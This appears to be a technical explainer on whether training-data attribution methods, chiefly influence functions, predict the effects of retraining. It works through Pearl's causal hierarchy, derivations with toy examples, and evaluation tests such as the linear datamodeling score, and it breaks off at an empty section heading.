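# Can explanations of a model's behaviour predict what changes to its training data or architecture would do?

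## What is the gap between explaining a behaviour and predicting the effect of a training change?

Attribution methods divide responsibility for a machine-learning model's behaviour among its possible sources. Some score each example in the training data, some score each internal part of the model, and some score each word or pixel of an input. People use the scores to explain what a model did and to decide what to change. For example, if certain documents score highest for an unwanted behaviour, they might delete those documents and train again. Using the scores this way requires predicting how a model that does not exist yet will behave.

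Checking such a prediction directly means training the new model, which takes a lot of compute. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) points out that properly checking a method requires retraining on many different subsets of the data. It is therefore always tempting to rely on the method's score instead of retraining.

### How training produces a behaviour

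A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). What it returns depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training sets their values. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit a training example. The gradient of the loss collects its derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and so gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way:

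$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters after $t$ steps, $z_t$ is the example in use (in practice, a batch of examples), $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. A training run is the whole sequence of steps from a starting point to a finished model. Its result depends on the data and on random choices, such as the order of the examples.

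Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives it broad abilities but does not make it a coherent assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with example prompts and desired responses.

The function consists of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer produces for a given text are called its activations. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, most layers contain several attention heads, small units that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. After training, the model uses the same weights to compute new activations for each prompt.

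### Three claims about one habit

For example, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with published training data, on a sample of about 25,000 documents, starting from the stage just before SFT. One of the habits they studied was the model's tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. They wrote 100 test questions and had another language model grade the answers against a rubric. A reply scores +5 if it prominently tells the user "your feelings are valid", and −5 if it deals only with the facts of the situation. This grade is the behaviour measure. Only about 0.2% of the documents, roughly fifty, contain "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern".

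A researcher could make three quite different claims about this habit.

The claim that certain documents resemble the behaviour is a claim of **association**. It can be established with a word search, a language model that grades each document against the rubric, or a probe, which is a simple classifier that separates the model's activations on text that validates a user from its activations on other text. None of these methods involves changing the model or the data. Ranking documents this way also always produces a top entry, whether or not that document caused the behaviour. *Where do LLM values come from* makes this point about attribution scores in general, with the example of an OLMo model that had learned to validate a user's psychosis during training on preferred and rejected answers. The highest-scoring training example favoured compliance and the lowest-scoring one favoured refusal,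 but the scores did not explain why the first kind of example had prevailed over the second.

An example of a **component effect** is that silencing an attention head reduces the behaviour. In an invented case, a researcher sets one head's output to zero while the model answers the 100 questions, and the average grade falls from +3 to +1. This would be a causal finding about the finished model, but it would not connect the head to any document.

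The training counterfactual is that a model trained without these documents would say the phrase less. To test this, Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring documents, retrained from the same starting point and asked the same questions again. As a control, they removed the same number of documents at random, since a smaller training set might itself change the habit. Removing the top-scoring tenth, about fifty times as many documents as contain the phrase, did not make the model say it any less, so a prediction based on a sound association can evidently still fail.

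### Fixed weights and a new training run

When the researcher silences the head, the model's weights don't change. The later layers use those same weights to process an input that may never have occurred in training. The drop in the grade measures how much the finished model relies on that head.

A change to the training data takes effect before the weights reach their final values. Removing a document at step $t$ changes $\theta_{t+1}$, so each later gradient is computed at a different point, through to the end of the run. The remaining documents then push the weights in slightly different directions. If some of them also teach the habit weakly, their effect on the weights can grow, because the model has learned less of the habit elsewhere and its loss on them is higher.

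Removing a component from a trained model can have a different effect from training without it, as a toy model shows. Suppose the output is $w_1 + w_2$, with one weight for each of two "heads", and training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-1)^2$ with both weights starting at zero. The weights have the same gradient, so each ends at 0.5 and the output is 1. Silencing the first head in the finished model cuts the output to 0.5. If the model is instead trained without that head from the start, the second weight rises to 1, and so does the output. The component effect is a loss of 0.5 and the training counterfactual is zero, and both numbers are exact. The same can happen with data. If two identical documents each teach the output 1, deleting either leaves a model that still returns 1. A real network may well fail to compensate when retrained, but the silencing experiment doesn't show whether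 it will.

Research on image classifiers ran into a version of this problem. One common test of methods that score the parts of an input is to delete the pixels a method ranks highest and check whether the model's prediction falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, recounts an objection by Hooker and colleagues that the prediction may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues therefore masked the high-ranking pixels throughout the dataset, trained a new model, and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on randomly masked images. This makes the masked images familiar to the new model, but it doesn't test which pixels the original model used. The new model can learn to use other pixels that carry the same information, so its success would not show that the original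 model had ignored the masked ones.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats the case in which a learner's behaviour influences what data it receives later. Changing one training example can then change the later data too, and an estimate that keeps the recorded data fixed leaves out that part of the effect.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a standard scheme for sorting such questions. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes three levels:

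- **Association**, or seeing. What does a symptom tell me about a disease? The notation is $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that one observes $x$.
- **Intervention**, or doing. If I take aspirin, will my headache go? The notation is $P(y\mid do(x))$, where $do$ marks that someone sets $x$ instead of merely observing it.
- **Counterfactual**, or imagining. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The notation is $P(y_x\mid x',y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ are what actually happened.

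*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about interventions usually look forward and counterfactual questions look back. Evidence from a lower level of the hierarchy does not generally answer a question at a higher one. To illustrate the step from observation to intervention, Pearl uses a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Past sales records alone cannot answer this, because customers react to the new price and earlier price rises may have happened under different conditions. For the step from intervention to counterfactuals, he uses drug trials. A trial shows what the drug does on average, but nobody can go back and see how the treated patients would have fared without it.

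In Pearl's terms, a resemblance between training documents and a model's habit is an association, and silencing an attention head is an intervention. Questions about retraining can concern either interventions or counterfactuals. "If we train without these documents, how much will the resulting models validate feelings, averaged over runs?" is about an intervention, because someone sets the data. "Would this very model have had the habit if those documents had been missing?" is about a counterfactual. Attribution researchers tend to use the word "counterfactual" for both, but a developer choosing a dataset mostly needs the answer to the first.

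Pearl's obstacle to the backward-looking question is also weaker here than in medicine. A training run is a computer program, so a laboratory that kept the data, code and random seeds can run it again with one thing changed. Researchers still have to define that change, since deleting a document shifts the contents of every later batch unless another document takes its place. But the main barrier is the cost of computing.

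Silencing an attention head and retraining a model can both be interventions, but the first acts on a trained model and the second on the process that produces one, so the gap between them is not simply a matter of levels. Similarly, an experiment testing aspirin for headaches does not show what an experiment with diet would find.

### Naming the quantity

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) build on Pearl's scheme in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They propose that every claim in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, should specify three things. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question, as distinct from the estimate that a method returns. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations that the claim concerns. The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

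Their worked example is refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not yet that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusals, the researcher may conclude that those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. That evidence is not enough to call this *the* refusal mechanism, or to expect it to hold against new jailbreaks.

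The interventions that Joshi and colleagues list act on inputs, activations, representations (activations re-expressed in other coordinates) and weights. Fine-tuning appears there as a way to modify an existing model's weights. The data that produced those weights is not on the list, so a claim about training needs a further class of intervention. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, set one out for data. They define the influence of a training example by three choices: the behaviour measure $B$, the intervention on the example (removing it, say, or giving it more weight), and the training process that turns this intervention into a new model. With $\theta_{\mathcal D}$ for the actual model, $\theta^{\mathrm{cf}}$ for the new one and $q$ for the test query, the estimand is

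$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta^{\mathrm{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal D})\right]$$

where the expectation averages over the randomness of training and evaluation. For the validating model, the three claims then come out as follows.

| Claim | Estimand | Intervention | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How closely a document matches the rubric, compared with other documents | None | Whether the document affected the habit at all |
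| Component effect | Change in the average grade when the head's output is zero | On activations, with the weights fixed | Whether other heads could do the same work, and which data shaped this one |
| Training counterfactual | Average grade of models trained without the documents, minus that of models trained with them | On the data, with the weights learned anew | Which of the removed documents mattered, and whether the result carries over to another dataset or a larger run |

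Stating the estimand, the quantity a method is meant to estimate, separates a poor approximation of the right quantity from an accurate calculation of a different one. Li and colleagues tested this on a clothing-image classifier simple enough for them to compute the quantities accurately. Removing an example and giving it more weight produced different rankings of the same training examples. The ranking from a single gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the one from letting the model settle again after a tiny change of weight, which is what influence functions estimate. More accurate computation would not remove such a disagreement, because the two rankings measure different effects.

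Joshi and colleagues also describe a common error in which researchers swap activations between two runs of a model, find that a set of components changes the output, and call that set the mechanism. The experiment shows that the intervention is enough to shift the output, but not that the behaviour needs those components, because other pathways may produce it equally well. This matters for training because a new training run could strengthen one of those other pathways.

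In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found such overstatement in 53.5% of cases, where the wording suggested a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than the method reached. This figure is uncertain because language models did the annotating, with partial human checking, and the scheme treated "may encode" as "encodes". Excusing some conventional phrases lowered it to 47%. The figure measures how readers could take the language, so it doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong. But a reader who takes "stores" or "controls" literally could easily come to expect that removing the part of the model in question would remove the behaviour.

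Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others a pragmatic objection to all this, that a method should be judged by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks, leaving causal theory aside. They reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in real use. The pragmatic objection is strong for training changes, because one can retrain the model and check the result. But the reply matters again when the retraining is only a small version of the run of interest. In the abstract of its conference version, *Position* argues more bluntly that experiments on finished models support claims of cause and effect "but not necessarily predictions of model behaviour".

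### From the model to the world

Another error is to read an attribution as a fact about the world outside the model. The methods that Sarpong and Commey survey divide a single prediction among the input's features, usually by comparing the input with a reference input called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list three interpretations found in published applied work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that a higher-scoring feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon. No standard method supports any of these without strong extra assumptions.

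The one-unit reading can be wrong even about the model itself. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which Sarpong and Commey use to illustrate a different point. At $x=1$, with a baseline of 0, a method that accounts for the whole difference from the baseline gives the feature a score of about 0.993. Yet raising $x$ by one more unit changes the prediction by less than 0.007. The score covers the change between the baseline and the input, and the curve is nearly flat beyond $x=1$.

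An experiment on a model may not support a claim about the world. Suppose a model predicts whether a borrower will repay. Changing the income field on the form and watching the output is an experiment on the model, but raising the borrower's actual income is a different intervention. It would probably change the account balance and other fields too, and the model may have been using income as a sign of something else. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Janzing and colleagues that gives some attributions a causal meaning if the model approximates the true conditional average well and the user has specified the correct causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. The attribution method does not supply that graph. Similarly, a high score for the word "grief" in a user's message may help explain why the model answered that the user's feelings are valid. It does not show whether such an answer helps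 grieving people, which would take a study of people, or whether the model learned to give it from documents about grief, which would take another training run.

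## What does an influence score estimate?

An influence function estimates how a behaviour measure would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how much an estimate depends on single observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a behaviour measure after removing one example and retraining the model. Measuring this effect directly takes a training run per example, which is impractical for a large language model. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the trained model.

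### From a change of weight to a score

Suppose there are $n$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Each example then has weight $1/n$. Now give one of them, $z$, an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the example's own weight, which amounts to removing it, and $\epsilon=+1/n$ adds a second copy. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

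$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon=0$ that derivative gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)=0\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

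$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves around $\hat\theta$. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$ points in the direction that raises the loss on $z$. The minus sign reverses this direction, because giving $z$ more weight makes the model fit it better. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the parameters move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply, because a large move there would raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

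The last step is to go from parameters to behaviour. If $f(\theta)$ is the behaviour measure, the chain rule gives the influence score:

$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The score is a rate, and multiplying it by $\epsilon$ gives the predicted change in $f$. A positive score means that more weight on $z$ raises $f$, so if $f$ is the loss on a test query, a helpful example has a negative score. Removing $z$ changes $f$ by a predicted $-I_f(z)/n$. Some papers define $\epsilon$ as the weight taken away, which flips the sign, so it's worth checking the convention before comparing scores.

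The formula takes little compute if it is evaluated in the right order. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) computes $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ once per query, then multiplies it by the gradient of each training example. $H$ has a row for every parameter, so for a large model it has to be approximated. The paper uses EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes the curvature within each layer using two much smaller matrices, with a correction for how strongly the loss curves along each direction those matrices define. This made influence functions practical for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

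### Removing one number from a mean

A simple example is a model with one parameter $\theta$, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 4. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H=1$. The gradient for the number 10 is $4-10=-6$, so $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon$ is 6. Removing the 10 means setting $\epsilon=-1/4$, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

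Nothing is wrong with the derivative. The error comes from treating a finite removal as if it were infinitesimal. In this case one can solve for the exact response:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)-4=\frac{6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

This is a curve with slope 6 at $\epsilon=0$, and the influence function follows the straight line with that slope. The curve's denominator is the Hessian after the change of weight. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the mean moves further than the influence function predicts. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this updated Hessian until they drop every term that isn't linear in $\epsilon$. Keeping the updated Hessian gives $-1.5/0.75=-2$, which is exact here. If we add a second 10 instead, the influence function overestimates the change, predicting a rise of 1.5 when the mean rises by only 1.2.

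For a mean, the error shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. The true shift is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted one, which makes it a third larger with four numbers and 0.01% larger with ten thousand. So this particular error may hardly matter for single examples in a large dataset, but it matters more for large groups of examples because they have more combined weight.

Koh and Liang also estimate the effect of rewriting an example, by moving its weight from the old version to the new one. If the 10 becomes a 6, the predicted shift is $\tfrac14(2-6)=-1$. This is exact because the swap leaves the Hessian unchanged. In a neural network, rewriting a document would generally change the Hessian.

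The formula makes a second straight-line approximation, this time of the behaviour measure $f$. Let $f$ be the loss on a query with the value 5. This loss is 0.5 when $\theta=4$. The influence score of the 10 is −6, so the formula predicts that removing it would raise the loss by 1.5. The loss actually rises by 4, to 4.5 at $\theta=2$. The formula gets the direction right but predicts less than half of the increase.

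### What neural networks lack

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian can be inverted there. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights can meet these assumptions. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that neural networks usually don't, because their loss surfaces are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train them to convergence.

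The two-weight model from the previous section, with the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, shows the problem with flat directions. Every point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ is a minimum. The Hessian is a two-by-two matrix of ones, which has no inverse. If a new example pushed only on $w_1$, part of that push would lie along the line, where the original loss is constant, and the formula would have no finite answer. The endpoint of training also depends on the starting point. Gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), but from (0.4, 0) to (0.7, 0.3).

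The usual fix is damping, which adds a small curvature $\lambda$ in every direction by replacing $H$ with $H+\lambda I$ (where $I$ is the identity matrix). In the two-weight model, the weights move along the flat line by 1,000 times the push in that direction when $\lambda=0.001$, and by 100 times when $\lambda=0.01$. So the choice of $\lambda$, which people often make for numerical stability, can have a large effect on the score.

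Damping may also be too weak to remove the Hessian's negative eigenvalues. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports an image network whose Hessian had a smallest eigenvalue of about −5, so the loss curved downwards in some direction, while the damping was only around 0.0001. Many researchers therefore also replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the common losses, $G$ never has a negative eigenvalue.

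Schioppa and colleagues also proved that the formula can still work when the loss has no single minimum. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, the formula correctly locates a nearby point where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero. But a new training run might not end up at that point.

### The response near the trained parameters

If the damped formula doesn't estimate retraining, what does it estimate? Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked this out by turning leave-one-out retraining into a practical influence score, one change at a time:

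1. Start the retraining from the trained parameters instead of the original initialisation.
2. Penalise movement away from those parameters. This is what damping amounts to.
3. Replace the training targets with the trained model's own predictions, so that unfinished training has no effect.
4. Replace the resulting curve with a straight line.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, because the matrix is too large to invert.

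The first three changes produce a different estimand, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, it is

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's output. The PBRF describes how the parameters would respond to a change in the weight of $z$ if they had to stay close to their current values and keep the model's other predictions roughly the same. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the classical formula is undefined for large networks, but the version with damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix is an exact influence function for the PBRF.

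To illustrate the third change with the four numbers, suppose training stopped early, with the parameter at 3 instead of 4. If training resumes without the 10, the parameter goes to 2, a move of −1. If it resumes with all four numbers, the parameter goes to 4, a move of +1. The move of −1 therefore combines an effect of −2 from removing the 10 with an effect of +1 from training for longer. Bae and colleagues consider the second effect a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than literal retraining in this respect.

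They tested this by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, for a range of small models. The first three changes explained most of the gap between influence scores and retraining. On five image networks trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the changes in test loss under the PBRF, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with those under full retraining. Twenty deletions is a small sample, and one network agreed less well with the PBRF by rank correlation (0.52), but overall the estimates matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining.

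Koh and Liang earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the results of retraining for a small convolutional network. But they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch, and they tested only the 100 examples with the highest influence, whose effects are probably easier to distinguish from noise.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". A high score is evidence about how the current model would respond to a small adjustment. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it is weaker evidence about a new training run, in which the model might learn differently. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They checked their own approximations against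 the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF reflects training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses the PBRF as its reference. Good agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but it is weak evidence about retraining.

### One step, a trajectory or a new minimum

Influence functions are only one way of scoring training data. Li and colleagues classify the common methods by their three choices of behaviour measure, intervention and training process:

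- Feature similarity compares the model's internal representations of the query and the training example. It is equivalent to the effect on the query's output of one step on an artificial objective that ignores the example's label.
- Gradient similarity multiplies the gradient of the query loss by the gradient of the example's loss. It estimates the effect of taking one extra training step on the example.
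- Trajectory methods combine such effects over the course of training.
- Influence functions add an infinitesimal weight and let the model settle again nearby.
- Leave-one-out removes the example and retrains, and works with any behaviour measure.

Gradient similarity is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$. Koh and Liang test this omission on a logistic regression that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. Without the Hessian, all training images with the same label as the test image seem helpful, because pixel values are never negative, but many of these images were harmful.

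Trajectory methods differ among themselves. TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, adds up gradient products from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Schioppa and colleagues object that a plain sum ignores how an early change alters the later steps. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to $\epsilon$ after $t$ steps, $\eta$ the step size and $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$. Then

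$$r_{t+1}=r_t-\eta H_t r_t-\eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

TracIn omits the middle term, which accounts for the change in later gradients once the parameters have moved. Unrolled differentiation keeps this term but takes more computation. In the four-number example, 100 steps of size 0.1 starting from zero give a derivative of 6.00 for the number 10 with the middle term included, the same as the influence function. Without it, the sum is 64 and grows by another 0.6 with every further step. If the omission changed every example's score by the same factor, their ranking would stay the same, but in a network the curvature differs between directions, so the ranking can change too.

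*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the step sizes shrink suitably and the training run settles into a local minimum, the derivative from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function plus a part along the flat directions that depends on the run's history. The proof allows for more than one minimum, but it requires that the example's gradient have no component along the flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training.

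Schioppa and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same recursion. They show that a small change of weight can push two runs apart exponentially as the steps accumulate, which makes a straight-line prediction useless. They observed this divergence when they continued training the language model BERT and an image network from intermediate checkpoints. Their result is compatible with the convergence proof, because that proof assumes that the run settles down. Experiments are needed to determine which result better describes a given training run.

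Mlodozeniec and colleagues also question whether the average effect is the right thing to estimate. Training involves random choices, so a dataset determines a distribution of models. In a simple regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A score for the average effect would tend to miss the second example, which might matter to a developer who cares about rare bad outcomes.

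### How much the choice of estimand matters

Li and colleagues measured how much these choices change the ranking of training examples. They trained a regularised logistic regression classifier, whose loss has a single minimum, on 20,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

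| What they varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and an added weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and an added weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
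| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

The logit is the model's raw score for the correct class, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score among the other classes. The soft margin always rises when the query loss falls, so it must give the same ranking as the loss.

The two rankings in the last row probably agree so little (0.043) because $H^{-1}$ greatly magnifies movement in flat directions, while a single gradient step treats all directions alike. Li and colleagues used a damping of 0.01 for this comparison, and a different value might have changed the result. The rankings agree more at the top, where they share 38% of their top-scoring 5%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Still, someone who used one of these methods to predict the other's estimand would get most of the order wrong.

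A check on a small image network, which has no single minimum, gave a similar result for one step and the inverse Hessian (0.058). The network's rankings for removal and added weight were also unrelated, with $\tau$ close to zero, and the two scores had opposite signs for around nine in ten examples or more. This pattern is consistent with an unfinished training run. If continued training shifts every result in the same direction, flipping the sign of the removal scores to make them comparable would turn that shared shift into disagreement.

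The behaviour measure also matters in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with worked explanations, after giving 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. They then used attribution scores to look for the altered examples and graded the results by average precision, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.1. Gradient similarity found the altered explanations with an average precision of 0.596 when the behaviour measure was the loss on the explanation, but only 0.242 when it was the model's margin for the right answer. Answer-based measures worked better for finding wrong answers, scoring between 0.64 and 0.94 across the methods tested, while explanation loss scored only 0.11 to 0.13. The loss on the whole response, a common default, averages over both parts, so a long explanation can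 outweigh a short answer.

### When only the final model is available

Leave-one-out retraining requires the training code, and trajectory methods require checkpoints. People who download an open-weight model often have neither. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that attribution has a different goal when only the final model and the training data are available. Measuring how much an example contributed to the model requires the training algorithm, so the goal becomes measuring how sensitive the final model is to the example.

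A document's influence score can fail to reflect the effect of training without that document. Suppose a fact appears in only one document, which the model has memorised perfectly. The gradient of that document's loss is then close to zero, and so is its gradient-similarity score or damped influence score. But a model trained without the document would not know the fact.

As a reference for sensitivity, Wei and colleagues propose further training. They continue training the final model without example $z_i$, continue it separately on the full dataset, and take the difference:

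$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta_{\text{further, without }z_i})-f(\theta_{\text{further, all data}})\right]$$

As before, the expectation averages over the randomness of training. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of training for longer. For the four numbers, if training stopped at 3 and $f$ is the parameter itself, the difference is $2-4=-2$, the true effect of leaving out the 10. This reference uses the ordinary training loss, unlike the PBRF.

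Wei and colleagues show that gradient similarity and influence functions both approximate further training, using a first-order or second-order expansion of the loss. They compared eight methods with actual further training on tabular, image and text data, averaging over 100 random seeds. Gradient similarity often matched further training well at first, then got worse as training continued. The more exact influence functions were steadier but never matched it as well as gradient similarity did at its peak. Agreement was much lower for all methods on the image and text models, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply them to language models.

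Schioppa and colleagues found that influence scores, too, can lose their predictive power as training continues. They reduced the weight of single training examples, continued training with the batches in the same order, and compared the changes in test loss with the scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell to around zero. They concluded that people should use influence scores only to predict short stretches of fine-tuning. To show that such predictions are still useful, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported a given mistake and fine-tuned the model on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples did, but for the image network it corrected only about 2% more.

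## How closely do influence scores match actual retraining?

Leave-one-out retraining is the direct check on an influence score. Repeating this check for many examples gives a list of predicted changes in the behaviour measure and a list of observed ones. Researchers usually compare the order of the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's $\tau$, runs from −1 to 1.

Removing one example from a large dataset usually affects a neural network much less than the random differences between training runs do, so noise can easily hide the effect. Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing a document raises its average by 0.01. To estimate that rise with a standard error of half its size, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled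 Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that correlations fell sharply for every method they tested when they removed only one example. A low correlation in such a test may therefore be due more to noise than to errors in the method.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once gives a larger effect to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard test, works like this:

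1. Draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, all the same size (half of the data, for example).
2. Train one or more models on each subset and average the behaviour measure $f$ for a query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores $\tau(z)$ of the examples in it. This sum is the prediction.
4. Compute Spearman's correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the observed averages, then average it over many queries.

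For one query, this gives

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\;\big\{\mathbb{E}\,[f(\theta(S_j))]\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

where $\theta(S_j)$ is a model trained on $S_j$. The test is expensive. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, which meant training 500 models for the language model GPT-2 and 10,000 for each small regression task.

A high LDS shows that a method can rank random subsets of the training data, but not that it predicts the size of their effects, because multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found that the predictions of two popular methods were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them beside the true losses.

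Random removal also leaves the mix of the data much as it was, whereas a developer usually wants to remove everything from one source, everything on one topic, or whatever scores highest. If two identical documents teach the same fact, a method can correctly score each at zero, because removing one leaves the other. Randomly removing 1% of the data deletes both copies about once in 10,000 draws, so a test with 100 subsets would almost certainly not reveal that deleting both erases the fact. Some top-scoring examples rank highly because the method overestimated their influence, so removing the top-scoring group will tend to have a smaller effect than predicted. The LDS also doesn't test predictions about rewriting documents, since it only includes or excludes them.

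Bae and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted test. They took 100 test examples that a model classified correctly. For each one, they removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained three times. They then counted how many of the 100 the new models got wrong on average. This is closer to how people use attributions, but a flipped classification is a coarse measure, and the test gives little information about examples with middling scores.

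### Early results

The best-known negative result is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021), which people cited for years as evidence that influence functions cannot predict leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. But as Bae and colleagues explain, the paper's reference values came from training the finished network further without the example. If the network had not converged, these values partly reflect the additional training.

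Two later methods shaped how the field measures success. Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. They train many models on random subsets of the training data, then fit a simple function that predicts a model's output from which examples were included. This can work well but is impractical for a large model. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of the retraining by treating the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters near their final values. It also compresses the gradients with random projections and averages over several models. Bae and colleagues take the LDS from the TRAK paper.

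Neither TRAK nor influence functions with EK-FAC came close to a perfect score. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, both had an LDS below 0.4.

### Following the training run

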